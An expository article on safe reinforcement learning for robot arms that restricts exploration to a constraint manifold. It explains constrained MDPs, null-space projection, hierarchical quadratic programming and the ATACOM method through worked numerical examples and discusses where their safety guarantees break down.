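# Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning by Restricting Exploration to a Constraint Manifold

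## Trial-and-error learning on a robot arm, and the geometry of safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. On a physical robot these trials are dangerous, because an arm that has not yet learned its task can hit a person, the table or its own joint stops. Restricting exploration to a constraint manifold is one way to make the trials safe. An engineer writes the safety requirements as equations, a controller uses a model of the robot to compute which motions satisfy them, and the learning algorithm chooses only among those motions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety in terms of harm to people, the robot, the objects it handles and its surroundings. The survey also counts hazardous instructions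 and misread goals as safety problems, but constraint equations do not address those.

### Learning by trial and error

At each time step the robot is in some state s, which for an arm usually means the positions and velocities of its joints together with the positions of any objects that matter. It carries out an action a, such as a velocity command for each joint. The state changes, and the robot receives a reward r, a number that measures progress on the task. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return,

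E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training proceeds in episodes, attempts of limited length after which the robot goes back to a starting position. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, used episodes of 250 time steps on a Franka arm, with a person resetting the scene after each one.

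An agent has to try a new action to find out whether it is better than a familiar one, and it usually does this by adding randomness to its commands. A Gaussian policy outputs a mean command and a standard deviation, and the robot executes a random draw from that normal distribution. If the mean for a joint is 0.1 radians per second and the standard deviation is 0.3, about one draw in twenty falls above 0.7 or below −0.5. At fifty commands a second, that means two or three large jerks every second. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the developers of ATACOM (the main constraint-manifold method), warns that such random exploration can break constraints, which on a robot often causes a major system failure.

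Most of the experiments on these methods use soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). It trains two kinds of neural network side by side. The critic estimates the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state, and the actor is the policy itself, which the algorithm adjusts towards actions that the critic rates highly. What makes it "soft" is the objective,

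J(π) = Σ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ].

H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and the temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. The entropy bonus keeps the robot from settling too early on one way of doing the task, but it also means that SAC rewards the randomness that makes unguarded exploration dangerous.

SAC is an off-policy algorithm, so it stores every step in a replay buffer and trains on the stored data repeatedly, whereas on-policy algorithms need fresh data for nearly every update. This matters on hardware because, as Haarnoja and colleagues note, even fairly simple tasks can take deep reinforcement learning millions of steps. At fifty steps a second, a million steps takes about five and a half hours of continuous motion. In a follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues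 added a procedure that tunes α automatically, and trained a walking robot and a dexterous hand in the real world.

Most training happens in simulation. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and that nothing breaks when one falls over. But simulators usually treat links as perfectly rigid, reduce contact to points or springs, and leave out wear. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting these errors, and it may then be dangerous on a real robot.

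As and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Their simulation-trained arm found and approached a cube but often failed to grasp it, mainly because the simulator modeled the contact between gripper and cube inaccurately and because real camera images differed from rendered ones. After about ten minutes of further SAC training on the real arm, including resets, it succeeded almost every time. That is a strong argument for learning on the robot, but people still had to look after resets and safety, and the gain depended on updating the actor slowly. When the actor and critic changed at the same pace, training became unstable and the policy failed to improve, because the actor was learning from a critic whose estimates were still inaccurate for the real arm. A good starting policy therefore doesn't guarantee that later policies will be good, let alone safe.

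### A budget for cost, or a limit at every step

The most common way to write safety into reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 whenever the robot touches something it should not, and asks for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

The left side is the expected cumulative cost and d is a budget. Because the budget applies to an average of sums, safe behavior at some times can offset violations at others. With d = 5 and no discounting, an arm that spends 100 time steps pressed against the table in one episode out of twenty, and incurs no cost in the other nineteen, meets the requirement exactly.

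A stricter alternative uses a constraint function k, which is zero or negative when the state is safe and positive when it is not, and requires k(s) ≤ 0 at every time step. For a hand that must not go below the table top, k could be the table's height minus the hand's height. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. The closest to this one requires the cost to stay under a threshold at each step with probability 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) extends the requirement to all of training. The algorithm produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on as it learns, and every state the robot visits under any of them must be safe. From here on, "safe exploration" means this. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues,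 2026) uses the phrase more loosely, keeping the cumulative budget but requiring each training episode to respect it.

A limit on expected cumulative cost can also limit the probability of leaving the safe set. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a choice of cost for which, without discounting, the constraint keeps the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode at or below some small δ. The probability of any unsafe step in the episode is then also at most δ. The converse does not hold, because a policy that rarely leaves the safe set but stays out for a long time when it does can satisfy the probability limit and still exceed the cost limit. Even with a small δ, unsafe steps can still occur over thousands of episodes.

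The larger difficulty with CMDP methods is what happens before they converge. Many of them use a Lagrange multiplier λ, and train the policy to maximise return minus λ times cost. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier by

λ ← λ + η (measured cost − d),

with η a small step size, and never lets it fall below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The price goes up only after the robot has already overspent. Take a budget of 25, a measured cost of 45 and η = 0.01. Each update raises λ by 0.2, so if risky behaviour stops paying only when λ reaches 1, the robot goes through five rounds of excessive cost first. Once the cost does fall, λ is still high and comes down just as slowly, and the policy may be needlessly timid until the risk pays again. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for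 State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle of violation and overcaution.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how often policies violated safety constraints during training on two simulated vehicle tasks. They count a violation when the policy's cumulative cost exceeds its limit, a more forgiving standard than counting any single unsafe time step. With the classical multiplier, proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, was in violation for 68% of training on one task and 81% on the other. Their own update rule, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, reduced these figures to 42% and 47%, and the best combination of algorithm and update rule in the comparison reached 29% and 34%. Part of the remainder is deliberate, since the improved rule starts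 with a loose budget and tightens it gradually. These tasks involve vehicles rather than arms, and faster multipliers may do better. But no multiplier that reacts to measured cost can prevent the first collision, because it adjusts only after the collision's cost has been measured.

Preventing the first collision requires knowledge from before learning starts. For a robot arm, engineers already have much of this knowledge, including the link lengths, the joint limits and often the position of the table. A safety filter uses it to correct unsafe actions after the policy outputs them. The methods in this section instead use it to define what each action does, which requires some geometry.

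### Joints, Jacobians and null spaces

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints, each of which either rotates or slides. The last link, where the hand or tool sits, is the end-effector. Given the joint positions q, one can compute where the end-effector is and how it is turned. The corresponding relation between velocities is linear at any given posture:

v = J(q) q̇.

Here q̇ lists the joint velocities, v is the velocity of the end-effector, and J is the Jacobian. *Manipulator Differential Kinematics* (Haviland and Corke, 2022) explains that each column of J gives the end-effector motion that one joint produces. The same construction works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the joint positions, including the value of a constraint function.

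Controllers mostly need the reverse: joint velocities that produce a wanted v. An arm is redundant when it has more joints than the task requires, and then there are infinitely many answers. The pseudoinverse,

J† = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹,

picks out the one with the smallest joint velocities. The formula breaks down in postures where J loses rank, such as an arm at full stretch, which cannot move its hand any further outward.

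What redundancy leaves over is the null space of J, the set of joint velocities that produce no end-effector motion at all. Placing and orienting a hand in space takes six numbers, so a seven-joint arm has one spare direction when it holds its hand still, as *Efficient and Reactive Planning for High Speed Robot Air Hockey* (2021) notes; the elbow can swing while the hand stays put. To reduce an arbitrary command to its harmless part, one multiplies it by the projector

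N = I − J†J,

where I is the identity matrix. In the second part of their tutorial, Haviland and Corke add N times any joint velocity to a controller's output and leave the end-effector's motion unchanged. *Adaptive Vision-Based Control of Redundant Robots with Null-Space Interaction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) lists the two properties that make this work: JN = 0, so nothing that passes through N moves the hand, and N² = N, so projecting twice is the same as projecting once.

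Two sliding joints mounted one on top of the other along the same rail make a small example. The hand's position is q₁ + q₂, so J = [1 1]. Then JJᵀ = 2, the pseudoinverse is the column (½, ½), and

N = [ ½ −½ ; −½ ½ ],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Suppose the hand must stay where it is and a learning algorithm proposes the exploratory command (0.4, 0), which moves only the lower joint. Multiplying by N gives (0.2, −0.2). The lower joint moves forward at half the proposed speed, the upper one moves back equally fast, and the hand stays still. A command of (0.3, 0.3), which would only move the hand, comes out as (0, 0). The learner can still explore, but along one direction and not two. Hierarchical control applies the same idea to ranked tasks, giving each task only the freedom that the more important ones leave.

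### Manifolds, tangent spaces and two kinds of constraint

On the rail, the projector is exact for motions of any size because the hand's position is a linear function of the joints. Rotating joints, by contrast, produce curves. A manifold, such as the circle x² + y² = 1, is a set that looks flat when magnified enough around any of its points. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, but a single number, the angle, specifies a position on it. The tangent space at a point consists of the directions in which one can move from that point and stay on the circle to first order. At (1, 0), these are the vertical directions.

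The null space gives the same answer. The circle is the set of points where f(x, y) = x² + y² − 1 = 0. The Jacobian of f is [2x 2y], which equals [2 0] at (1, 0) and sends only vertical vectors to zero. Liu and colleagues explain that, in general, m equations in n variables define a manifold of dimension n − m if the Jacobian has full rank m everywhere on it. The tangent space at each point is then the Jacobian's null space. Berenson and colleagues used constraint manifolds for robot arm motion planning in 2009, years before ATACOM.

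Moving along the tangent stays on the circle only to first order, so errors build up over repeated steps. A step of length 0.1 along the tangent from (1, 0) ends at (1, 0.1), slightly outside the circle. Ten such steps, each at right angles to the line from the centre, end at a radius of about 1.049. Twenty steps of half the length end at about 1.025. Digital controllers also act in steps, and Robohub's article reports that they drift in the same way, that a higher control frequency reduces the drift, and that ATACOM adds a correction to pull the robot back towards the surface.

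So far every constraint has been an equality. In one of the article's simulated tasks, a Kuka arm playing air hockey has to keep its end-effector on the plane of the table. This is one equation on the joint positions, which applies all the time and removes one dimension. A joint limit, by contrast, is an inequality. If joint 1 must not turn past 2.9 radians, the constraint function is k(q) = q₁ − 2.9, and the requirement is k(q) ≤ 0. This removes no dimension. The allowed joint positions form a region with an edge. Inside the region the arm may move in any direction, and at the edge joint 1 may turn back but not further.

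The plain projector handles this badly because the Jacobian of k is 1 for joint 1 and 0 for all the others. Projecting onto its null space would lock joint 1 wherever it was, even at the limit, where it should move away. Switching the projector on only near the limit would still lock the joint there. ATACOM instead adds a variable for the remaining margin, which turns the inequality into an equality and lets the joint move as long as the variable changes to match.

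## Hierarchical control that ranks safety tasks above the learned task

Hierarchical null-space control also avoids the locked joint, by keeping the joint limit as an inequality and solving a small optimisation problem at every time step. The limit then changes the motion only when the robot would otherwise break it. *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces* (Lundell, Krug and colleagues, 2018) builds a learning method on this kind of control. It splits a skill such as grasping into ranked tasks. Avoiding collisions and joint limits comes first, followed by any further prior knowledge, such as which way the gripper should face, and then the movement that the robot has to learn. The policy controls only this lowest-ranked task.

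### Tasks as limits on velocity

A task begins with a task function e(q), which measures how far the robot is from meeting the task. Lundell and colleagues give the example of a point on the hand that has to reach a plane. If p(q) is the point's position, n the direction perpendicular to the plane and d the plane's offset from the origin, then e(q) = nᵀp(q) − d is the remaining distance. The task limits the rate at which this distance changes, with J the Jacobian of e:

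J q̇ ≤ ė*.

Here ė* is the highest allowed rate. Reversing the signs gives a lower limit, and setting the upper and lower limits to the same value gives an equality. The same form can therefore express both "stay above the table" and "stay on the table".

For a safety task, e can be a constraint function k, with ė* = −βk(q) for some positive gain β. With the earlier joint limit, k(q) = q₁ − 2.9, and a β of 2 per second, the joint may turn towards its limit at up to 0.4 radians per second when it is at 2.7 radians, at up to 0.1 radians per second at 2.85 radians, and not at all at 2.9 radians. It may turn away from the limit at any speed. If it has passed the limit, k is positive, so ė* is negative and the joint must turn back.

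The policy supplies ė* for the learned task. Lundell and colleagues used a simple policy made of bump-shaped functions spread over the workspace, each with an adjustable weight. The velocity command at a given hand position is an average of these weights, with the nearest bumps counting most. Their learning algorithm, PoWER, adds random noise to the weights, runs several attempts, and shifts the weights towards the noise that earned the highest rewards. Other algorithms could replace it, because the safety tasks are outside the policy.

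### A quadratic program for each rank

Tasks can conflict, and the controller still has to output a command. Each task therefore gets a relaxation variable s, the amount by which the robot may miss it, and the controller makes s as small as possible. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic quantity to minimise and linear constraints. The controller solves one program for each rank, from the top down. At rank p it stacks the Jacobians of all tasks of that rank into a matrix Aₚ and their rates into a vector bₚ, and solves

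minimise ½(‖sₚ‖² + μ‖q̇‖²) over q̇ and sₚ,

subject to Aᵢ q̇ ≤ bᵢ + sᵢ* for i = 1, …, p − 1,

and Aₚ q̇ ≤ bₚ + sₚ.

The starred values are the relaxation variables from the higher ranks, which the controller has already computed and now holds fixed. If the collision task needed no relaxation, its s* is 0 and every later program must satisfy it in full. The small term μ‖q̇‖² keeps the joints from moving very fast near postures where J loses rank. A low-level controller then makes the motors follow the joint velocities from the last program.

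The scheme comes from humanoid robotics. Earlier controllers ranked tasks with null-space projectors, which handle only equalities, so engineers often represented an obstacle as a potential field that artificially repels the robot. Escande, Mansard and Wieber (2014), in *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, point out that such a field is unsuitable for the top rank because it acts even when the obstacle is far away. Kanoun, Lamiraux and Wieber (2011), in *Kinematic control of redundant manipulators*, removed the need for these fields by using the sequence of quadratic programs.

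*Prioritizing linear equality and inequality systems*, an earlier paper by Kanoun, Lamiraux and colleagues, proves the result behind the freezing step. All the best solutions at a given rank satisfy the same inequalities and miss the others by the same amounts, so a lower rank can choose among them without making a higher task worse. The paper also illustrates the difference between ranking tasks and trading them off with the humanoid HRP-2, which had to reach for a ball under an object while looking at it. When reaching was ranked above looking, the robot let its gaze drift once its head neared the edge of the table, and it reached the ball. It got stuck partway when both tasks had the same rank.

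Computing a similar motion took about four times as long as the motion itself, partly because the top task reappears in every later program. Escande and colleagues wrote a solver that handles all the ranks together and is fast enough for the usual control rate of a humanoid.

### A wall, and then a box

Take again the two sliding joints on one rail, and put a wall at the end of it. The hand's position is q₁ + q₂. If the hand is 0.05 metres from the wall and β is 2, the top-ranked task is

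q̇₁ + q̇₂ ≤ 0.1,

in metres per second. The learned task is to follow whatever joint velocities the policy proposes. Suppose it proposes (0.4, 0.2), which would send the hand towards the wall at 0.6. The first program can meet the limit, so s₁* is 0. The second looks for the velocities nearest to the proposal that respect the limit. The proposal is 0.5 too fast, and the smallest change that fixes this takes half from each joint, which gives (0.15, −0.05). The hand still approaches the wall, at exactly 0.1.

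A proposal of (−0.3, 0.1) moves the hand away from the wall at a speed of 0.2. The μ term scales it down slightly but otherwise leaves it unchanged. The projector N from the earlier example would have turned it into (−0.2, 0.2) and held the hand still, even though retreating is safe. With a single safety rank and a policy that commands every joint, the calculation is the same as a simple safety filter's. The hierarchy offers more than such a filter when there are more ranks or when the policy controls only part of the motion.

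Suppose someone pushes a box up behind the hand until the clearance zones around the wall and the box overlap and the hand is inside both. The wall task requires the hand to back away, q̇₁ + q̇₂ ≤ −0.1, and the box task requires it to move forward, q̇₁ + q̇₂ ≥ 0.3. If both tasks have the top rank, the first program minimises the sum of the squared violations, which gives a hand velocity of 0.1 and violates each limit by 0.2. The hand moves towards the wall, and too slowly to satisfy the box task.

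The controller then holds both misses fixed, and the second program has to keep the hand at exactly 0.1. The proposal (0.4, 0.2) becomes (0.15, −0.05), the same command as before the box arrived. The proposal (−0.3, 0.1) would have moved the hand away from the wall, but it becomes (−0.15, 0.25), which moves the hand toward it. The problem is visible only in the relaxation variables, so someone who trains a robot this way needs to monitor them. Ranking the wall above the box would remove the compromise, so the hand would back away at 0.1 and miss the box's limit by 0.4.

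### How far the guarantee reaches

The programs guarantee that the learned task cannot make the robot miss a higher-priority task by more than it would have otherwise. This is very useful because it holds for an untrained policy as well as for a good one, but it rules out collisions only under further conditions. The box shows that Lundell and colleagues claim too much when they say that, whatever exploration strategy the learner uses, "by definition the resulting motion can not violate higher prioritized tasks".

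The top-ranked tasks must be achievable together. They are if the obstacles are fixed and the robot starts in a safe state, because every k is then zero or negative, so every limit −βk is zero or positive and standing still satisfies them all. Conflicts become possible when an obstacle moves or appears, when the robot is already in an unsafe state, or when the top rank also includes a task that requires motion, such as returning to a plane. The argument also assumes that the robot can stop instantly, which is a fair approximation for a slow, light arm but a poor one for a fast or heavy arm.

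The controller computes k and J from the nominal model, so errors in the model become errors in the safety limit. If the real gripper reaches 2 cm further than the modelled one, it can go 2 cm into the wall while the computed k still indicates a safe state. The controller also ignores any obstacle that nobody has turned into a task, because that obstacle has no row in any of the matrices.

Tracking error can also carry the hand past the limit, because the programs output velocities that the joints follow only approximately. Suppose the hand always moves towards the wall 0.02 metres per second faster than commanded. With β = 2 and a policy that keeps pushing forward, the hand comes to rest where −βk + 0.02 = 0, which is 1 cm past the limit. A larger β reduces the overshoot, but it also lets the hand approach faster and brake later, which is harder for the joints to track.

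Herzog, Righetti and colleagues (2013) ran sequences of quadratic programs on a torque-controlled humanoid and named model errors and computing time as the likely problems on real hardware. Their controller worked for balancing, but they had to simplify the optimisation to fit it into a fast torque loop. Lundell and colleagues' trials were easier because the obstacles were fixed and known, and the simulated arm never collided while the avoidance task was in place.

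### Reinforcement learning beneath the constraints

In *Null Space Based Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Safety Constraints*, Yang, Stork and Stoyanov (2021) kept the hierarchy and allowed reinforcement learning methods with continuous actions at its lowest rank. Joint limits and obstacles still rank higher, and the policy acts only in the null space of those constraints. They state essentially the same guarantee as Lundell and colleagues, and it depends on the same conditions.

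They also introduced several constraint phases, set in different operational spaces (the coordinates that describe a task, such as hand position), to guide the robot's exploration. Lundell and colleagues had already used a simple version of this idea in their grasping trials. The hand had to stay on a wide cylinder around the object during the attempt and on a narrower one afterwards, so that the gripper closed in on the object.

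They also add a penalty for violating higher-ranked constraints to the training loss, to speed up learning. The penalty still has a use when the hierarchy prevents violations, because the hierarchy corrects only the motion and the policy can keep proposing unsafe commands. In the wall example, the proposals (0.4, 0.2), (0.5, 0.3) and (1.4, 1.2) all become (0.15, −0.05). The robot moves identically and earns the same reward each time, so the reward does not distinguish between the proposals, and they can drift far beyond the limit. A penalty on the excess would pull them back to the region where changing the proposal changes the motion. It would also apply when the top-ranked tasks conflict and a real violation occurs. Yang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

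### Later hierarchies, with and without learning

Later work sometimes ranks other tasks below the learned one. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for a six-legged robot that outputs a target position for each of its 18 joints. A ranked set of quadratic programs then computes the accelerations, contact forces and torques. The laws of motion, the torque limits and the joint limits rank first, followed in order by tracking the policy's targets, preventing the feet from slipping and keeping the body steady. The policy therefore cannot override a torque limit, but it can make the robot slip, because once the joints follow their targets, the no-slip task can change only how the body accelerates and how the legs share the load.

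Because this controller works with accelerations, the robot can no longer stop instantly, and the limits in the top rank can conflict with each other. Wang and colleagues convert each joint limit into an acceleration limit over the next ten control intervals, or 20 milliseconds. A joint that is 0.02 radians from its limit and moving towards it at 2 radians per second would have to brake at 100 radians per second squared to stay within the limit over that time. If the motor is too weak for that, the controller cannot satisfy both the joint limit and the torque limit.

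Wang and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation, with 4,096 copies of the environment running in parallel, so this is not safe exploration on a robot. They added the constraints on slipping only for deployment, and can adjust them without retraining. In twenty simulated trials on slopes and stairs, they counted slips of more than 4 cm, joint collisions and excessive torques. Their method had three incidents, two of them joint collisions, even though joint limits have the top rank in deployment. Two learned policies without constraints had fourteen incidents each. A conventional controller with the same constraints and no learning had only two, but it failed on the stairs.

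On hardware, the robot walked over plastic film coated with oil without joint collisions and stayed within its torque limits. When the same policy ran with an ordinary joint controller, the robot slipped badly after about eight seconds, collided with itself and exceeded the limits.

Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) used a ranked controller without learning in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*. It is intended for uses such as rehabilitation, where a person holds a handle on a robot arm and the arm responds like a spring. Some of its tasks use barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety margin may shrink, much as −βk does above. The controller never relaxes joint limits, torque limits or collision avoidance. Below these constraints, it ranks the feel of the handle first, a limit on the arm's kinetic energy second and the arm's spare motion last.

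On a real Franka arm, a sudden 0.2-metre shift in the spring's rest position left the force at the handle as designed but pushed the kinetic energy over its nominal limit. A second test, with a simulated oscillating force, also included a run with energy ranked first. In that run, the arm kept to the energy limit, but the handle followed its designed behaviour less closely. A safety task can therefore be violated if an engineer ranks it below performance.

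When two limits conflict, Lundell and colleagues' controller would return a compromise that breaks both. A strict set has no solution in that case, so the controller has no command to send unless it has a fallback. Luo and colleagues note that the set must not be empty and suggest guiding the person away from such situations, for instance through a virtual-reality headset. A robot that learns unattended would need an automatic fallback.

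Other systems combine ranked tasks with learning in different ways. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot that touches people with its whole arm learns how to rank its tasks from their contact preferences, and it tests each new ranking in simulation first. *PoSafeNet* (2026) builds a fixed ranking into a neural network that learns by imitation, with joint limits above obstacle avoidance for a two-link arm. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) uses a hierarchical controller to generate training data for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded motions and so needs no exploration.

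*Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning* (2026) is closer to the original idea. Its reinforcement learning policy commands velocities for the hand, and a quadratic program converts them into joint motions within the robot's limits. The policy needs no model of the arm's kinematics. However, the arm cannot produce every velocity everywhere in its workspace, so the policy has to learn from experience which commands the arm can fully carry out.

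## How the constraints are turned into a safe action space

In ATACOM (Acting on the TAngent space of the COnstraint Manifold), the policy outputs a vector u, and a fixed formula converts it into a motion that respects the constraints, as long as the robot model and the constraint functions are accurate. Liu, Günster and colleagues call the set of these vectors the safe action space. A quadratic program instead lets the policy propose any command and then changes the unsafe ones. The derivation below follows the version that Liu and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025.

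### From an inequality to a surface

Each constraint kᵢ(s) ≤ 0 gets a slack variable μᵢ ≥ 0. With k and μ standing for the lists of all K constraint functions and slack variables, the requirement becomes

c(s, μ) = k(s) + μ = 0.

For example, a sliding joint must not pass the end of its rail. If s is its position in metres and the rail ends at 0, then k(s) = s. When the joint is 30 cm short of the end, s is −0.3 and the slack μ is 0.3. All safe pairs (s, μ) lie on a half-line that starts at (0, 0). For a point that must stay inside the unit disk, x² + y² ≤ 1, the slack is 1 − x² − y², and the safe pairs form a dome over the disk, with zero height at the rim.

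This half-line or dome is the constraint manifold. K equations in S + K variables leave S dimensions, the same number as the original state, so an inequality does not reduce the robot's degrees of freedom. The Jacobian of c is [J_k I], where J_k is the Jacobian of k. The identity block gives this matrix full rank for any J_k, so its null space is the tangent space of the manifold at every point.

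If the joint moves towards the end of the rail at 0.1 metres per second, the slack must shrink at the same rate. But the equation s + μ = 0 also has solutions beyond the end, where μ is negative, so something must keep the slack from becoming negative.

### Slack dynamics and robot dynamics

Liu and colleagues treat each slack variable as a small system with a command of its own:

μ̇ = α(μ) u_μ.

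The command u_μ exists only in the computation. The function α is zero at μ = 0 and increases from there, so a given command changes the slack more slowly as the slack approaches zero. With α(μ) = 10μ and u_μ held at −1 metre per second, a slack of 10 cm shrinks to 3.7 cm after a tenth of a second and to 1.4 cm after two tenths. It keeps shrinking by the same proportion every tenth of a second and never reaches zero. To guarantee in general that the slack stays above zero, u_μ must be bounded and α must not be infinitely steep at zero.

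The robot model has to be control-affine, which means that the commands u_s enter it linearly:

ṡ = f(s) + G(s) u_s.

Here f(s) describes how the state changes without any command, and G(s) describes how the commands affect that change. For an arm that follows joint velocity commands, f is zero and G is the identity. Liu's *Safe and Reliable Robot Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* gives the example of a wheeled robot with position (x, y) and heading θ. Its commands are a forward speed v and a turning rate ω, so ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ and θ̇ = ω. The model is linear in v and ω even though the robot's path can curve.

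To stay on the manifold, the robot has to keep c constant:

ċ = J_k ṡ + μ̇ = 0.

Substituting the two sets of dynamics gives

J_k f + J_k G u_s + A(μ) u_μ = 0,

where A(μ) is a diagonal matrix with the values α(μᵢ) along its diagonal. The first term is the constraint drift, ψ = J_k f. Collecting the other two into one matrix, J_u = [J_k G  A(μ)], leaves

ψ + J_u [u_s ; u_μ] = 0.

Suppose the wheeled robot must not pass a wall at x = 5. The constraint function is x − 5, the drift is zero, and the condition becomes v cos θ + α(μ) u_μ = 0. When the robot faces the wall, cos θ is 1 and the slack must shrink by as much as the robot moves forward. The condition does not limit the robot's speed when it drives parallel to the wall, because cos θ is then 0.

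### The controller

The condition consists of K linear equations. With U robot commands and K slack commands there are U + K unknowns, so the equations have many solutions. ATACOM uses

[u_s ; u_μ] = −J_u†ψ − λ J_u†c + B_u u.

The term −J_u†ψ is the drift compensation. For example, a belt might carry the sliding joint towards the end of the rail at 0.2 metres per second. Here J_u = [1 α], and the pseudoinverse splits the compensation between the joint and the slack, so the joint moves against the belt at 0.2/(1 + α²) metres per second. With α = 10μ, this speed is less than 0.01 metres per second at a margin of 50 cm, 0.1 at 10 cm and 0.198 at 1 cm. Far from the end, the joint cancels little of the belt's motion and the margin shrinks, but near the end it cancels almost all of the motion.

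The contraction term, −λJ_u†c, pulls the robot back after a violation. In a safe state, the slack equals the margin, so c is zero and so is the term. If the joint is 1 cm past the end of the rail, the margin is negative but the slack cannot be, so c is about 0.01. With λ = 10 per second, the term moves the joint back at about 0.1 metres per second.

The tangential term, B_u u, depends on the policy's output, u. The columns of B_u are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space of J_u, so J_u B_u = 0 and the term has no effect on c for any u. There are U + K unknowns and K equations, so B_u has U columns when J_u has full rank. In the air hockey task, with seven joints and 21 constraints, J_u has 21 rows and 28 columns, and the policy still outputs seven numbers.

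Putting the controller back into the expression for ċ gives

ċ = ψ − ψ − λc + 0 = −λc.

A state on the manifold therefore stays there, and an error shrinks exponentially. The calculation requires that J_u has full row rank and that the robot can carry out u_s. Both are among the assumptions of the safety theorems.

### Where the learning algorithm plugs in

One time step of training runs as follows.

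1. The policy observes the state s and samples an action u.
2. ATACOM sets each slack variable to the current margin, μᵢ = max(−kᵢ(s), tolerance). Liu and colleagues use a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.
3. It computes J_k G, J_u and the drift ψ from the nominal model.
4. It computes a basis B_u for the null space of J_u.
5. It computes c = k(s) + μ.
6. It evaluates the controller formula, keeps u_s and discards u_μ.
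7. The robot carries out u_s and arrives in a new state s′ with reward r.
8. The learning algorithm stores (s, u, r, s′) and updates the policy.

ATACOM consists of steps 2 to 6. For the learning algorithm, these steps are part of the environment, like the motors. The replay buffer stores u rather than u_s, so the critic learns the value of commands in the safe action space and needs no information about the constraints. Nothing in steps 1 and 8 is specific to SAC. Liu, Tateo and colleagues trained two on-policy and three off-policy algorithms this way in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, the paper that introduced ATACOM.

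The policy's random noise also passes through B_u. If the robot moves towards a nearby limit at only a tenth of the commanded speed, a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second produces a standard deviation of only 0.03 metres per second in that direction. SAC's entropy bonus depends on the randomness of u, so the policy can receive the full bonus while the robot hardly moves.

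### The slack function and β

Liu and colleagues compare two choices of α, each with a parameter β:

linear: α(μ) = βμ

exponential: α(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1

Return to the sliding joint without the belt. J_u is [1 α], and the vector (α, −1)/√(1 + α²) spans its null space. A command of one unit towards the end of the rail therefore moves the joint at α/√(1 + α²) units. With β in units of one per metre, the factors are:

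| Margin | Exponential, β = 1 | Exponential, β = 10 | Exponential, β = 100 | Linear, β = 1 | Linear, β = 10 | Linear, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 cm | 0.10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 cm | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

At β = 10, the two functions are nearly equal at 1 cm because exp(βμ) − 1 is close to βμ when βμ is small. Farther from the limit, the exponential function returns control to the policy sooner. This is an advantage because a robot well clear of every limit should move almost as if there were no limits.

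A small β slows the robot long before it needs to slow down. At β = 1, the joint travels at about half the commanded speed when it is still half a metre from the end of the rail. A large β avoids this but leaves very little distance in which to slow down, and a digital controller updates the speed only at intervals. For example, if the commanded speed is 1 metre per second, the controller runs at 50 steps a second and the joint is 1 cm from the end of the rail, then with exponential slack and β = 10 the joint moves 2 mm before the next update. With β = 100, it moves 17 mm and ends up 7 mm past the end, because the speed isn't recalculated as the margin shrinks during the step.

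Very large values of β also cause numerical problems. At β = 100 and a margin of 50 cm, the exponential function gives an α of about 5 × 10²¹. If J_u has this number in one row and numbers near 1 in another, ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with about sixteen significant digits, cannot handle the two rows together accurately.

Liu and colleagues tested the linear and exponential slack functions on a simulated point robot that had to reach a target without touching a round obstacle. They trained it with SAC at 100 steps a second, with β set to 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, and repeated each combination 25 times. The robot never hit the obstacle during training. It reached the target in every setting except linear slack with β = 0.3, which distorted the commands so much that the robot was too slow. Larger values of β and the exponential function both led to higher rewards. The experiment shows clearly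 how a small β hurts performance, but not how large β can be before it becomes dangerous, because no setting caused a collision at that control rate.

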